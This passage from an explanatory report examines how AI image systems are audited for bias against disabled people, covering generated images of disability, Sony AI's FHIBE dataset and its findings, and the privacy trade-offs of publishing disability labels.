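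The automatic analysis was less reliable for comparing the two models. It rated Stable Diffusion XL's pictures of mental disorders as more negative, but the human judges found DALL·E 3's more negative in 66 of 93 judgements. Tian and colleagues noticed that DALL·E 3 produced richer scenes, which may have made the sadness more vivid to people.

Some of the pressure to make disability visible in images comes from users. Mack, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Interface Support for Evaluating Disability Bias in AI-Generated Images*, asked 103 people to choose generated pictures for an imagined presentation about disability. Participants wanted the people in the pictures to "look" disabled. Several gave high ratings to a picture of a weary-looking woman at a post office because her tiredness made chronic fatigue syndrome visible. A short lesson on stereotypes made participants less willing to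 use stereotyped pictures, but the pictures' average rating fell by only 0.6 points on a seven-point scale.

People sometimes welcome a marker in images that depict them. In a smaller study by the same team, a woman with post-traumatic stress disorder rejected a peaceful picture and kept rewriting her prompt until she got one that showed the anger and stress she had experienced. An automatic checker flagged that picture as a stereotype, but she disagreed.

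A single picture can show an invisible condition only by adding a visible sign, which most people with the condition do not show most of the time. This limits what auditors can learn from generated images. If they test a system on pictures of "a disabled person", they will mostly test it on older people in wheelchairs, much like the auditor of the video interviews.

### Asking people: FHIBE

Auditors who want to include people without visible markers have to ask them. The most thorough attempt so far to build an image collection this way is the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) from Sony's AI research division, which contains 10,318 photographs of 1,981 people from 81 countries and areas. Xiang, Andrews and colleagues described it in *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (*Nature*, 2025).

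Participants sent in pictures of themselves and reported their age, pronouns, ancestry, nationality and skin tone. They also described their hair, eyes, facial marks, pose and surroundings. Paid annotators added only what they could see in the picture, such as the outline of the body. The team asked for pronouns because people state them publicly more often than their gender identity, and for ancestry because racial categories differ between countries.

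Sony AI paid about $308,500 for 28,703 images and roughly $450,000 more for checks, legal advice and a data platform. It rejected nearly two-thirds of the images, many because of faulty consent or copyright forms. Total spending was about $74 per published photograph, not counting the time of 25 staff.

The detailed labels allowed the team to look for causes as well as gaps:

- Face detectors found people with "she" pronouns more reliably than people with "he" pronouns. For one detector, baldness was an important reason.
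- Programs that divide a face into parts did worse on older people, mostly because of grey or white facial hair.
- Face-verification programs were less accurate for people with "she" pronouns, whose hairstyles varied more between pictures.

The third result suggests that developers should make the program robust to changes in hairstyle, which might help more than collecting more photographs of women.

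Person detectors did better on lighter skin in tests on FACET, the photographs that annotators labelled by appearance, but better on darker skin in tests on FHIBE. Xiang and colleagues traced much of the difference to how much of the body was visible. When they kept only pictures with most of the body in view, the detector Faster R-CNN showed no significant gap by skin tone. A gap between groups in ordinary photographs may therefore partly reflect how people were sitting or what was in front of them.

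Two general-purpose models, both several years old, showed a different kind of bias. CLIP gave a gender-neutral label to 69% of people with "he" pronouns but 38% of those with "she" pronouns, as if men were the default. BLIP-2, which answers questions about pictures, gave toxic answers more often for people of African or Asian ancestry when asked what crime a person had committed.

### The missing labels in FHIBE

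Sony AI also asked FHIBE participants about disability. Answering was optional, and the company publishes only totals for the whole collection, so people who download it cannot compare a program's errors for disabled and non-disabled people. The same restriction applies to pregnancy, height and weight.

*Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet* (Hutiri and Hoag, 2025) lists no label for religion, and the terms of use forbid anyone to infer it from the images. The research team did compare people with and without headwear, which is probably the closest thing to a religious marker in the dataset.

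To prevent exploitation, the project excluded anyone whose disability or illness could seriously weaken their ability to protect themselves from abuse or neglect. Participants also had to pass a short English test to show that they could understand the consent form. These are good safeguards, but they probably exclude many people with intellectual disabilities, whom INCLUDE-BENCH also leaves out.

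The main alternative is Casual Conversations v2, the successor to Facebook's dataset of videos of paid participants. It includes many more people but shows much less of each person.

| | FHIBE | Casual Conversations v2 |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,981 | 5,567 |
| Material | 10,318 photographs | 26,467 videos |
| Framing | Whole body in most pictures, varied settings | Head and shoulders, facing the camera, mostly indoors |
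| Main regions | Africa (45%), Asia and Oceania (41%) | Asia and Oceania (50%), Latin America and the Caribbean (43%) |
| Outlines of bodies and faces | Yes | No |

FHIBE's creators made this comparison and had reason to stress their own dataset's strengths, but the differences in framing matter for disability whatever labels a dataset has. A head-and-shoulders video leaves out most of a wheelchair, a white cane or an artificial leg. It could help test whether a program misreads an unusual facial expression, but not whether a driverless car fails to notice a wheelchair user in the road.

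### The cost of exposing people

Sony AI had good reason to withhold the disability labels, because a public photograph labelled "epilepsy" would disclose the person's condition to anyone who recognised them. The terms of use forbid attempts to identify participants, but Hutiri and Hoag concede that no one can guarantee anonymity. Participants can withdraw, and users must then delete the old copy, but anyone who has already learned of a participant's condition will still know it.

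The harm from labelling a disability depends on whether the condition is visible. Labelling a wheelchair in a photograph discloses almost nothing beyond what the picture shows, and would let auditors test detectors on wheelchair users. Because labelling a hidden illness discloses much more, a dataset could publish labels for visible aids and keep diagnoses private. That would improve tests for people with visible aids but would not solve the problem facing the auditor of the video interviews.

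For hidden conditions, the organisation that holds the labels could run the tests itself. A developer would submit a program and receive only its error rate for disabled participants. This is safer than publishing the labels, but a dishonest developer could still extract them. For example, the developer could submit a program that fails only on one participant, whose photograph is public. An error rate above zero would show that this participant is disabled.

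The organisation could prevent this by adding a small random amount to each result, but the protection works well only for large groups. In a group of 50 people, one person's result changes the error rate by 2 percentage points. Random changes large enough to hide that person's result would also hide a real gap of 2 points. In a group of 2,000, one person changes the rate by 0.05 points, so the organisation could protect individuals and still detect a 2-point gap. FHIBE has fewer than 2,000 people in total, and its disabled participants have different conditions that an auditor would want to examine separately.

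Recruiting more disabled people would help with both privacy and accuracy. However, the companies that recruited FHIBE's participants generally paid more for people from hard-to-recruit groups, and Xiang and colleagues warn that such payments encourage people to misrepresent themselves. The team removed 3,848 suspicious images. It could sometimes spot a false location from a landmark in the background, but there is no comparable way to check a hidden disability from a photograph.

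People may also answer differently when they know their answers will be published. Stating one's pronouns can invite discrimination in some places, so FHIBE's participants could choose answers that were safe in their circumstances or decline some questions. This protects them, but a label can then reflect what a person was willing to make public. The people who leave a question blank may also be those whom a biased system would harm most.

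Inferring the missing labels from the pictures would not solve this problem. A classifier would mostly repeat what an observer can see in people with visible markers, and for everyone else it would carry the risks of stereotyping and exposure that Bogen describes. In India, most people's names carry information about their religion, even if they wear no religious dress. A photograph usually does not, so asking people remains the only sound way to find out, and some will reasonably refuse to answer.
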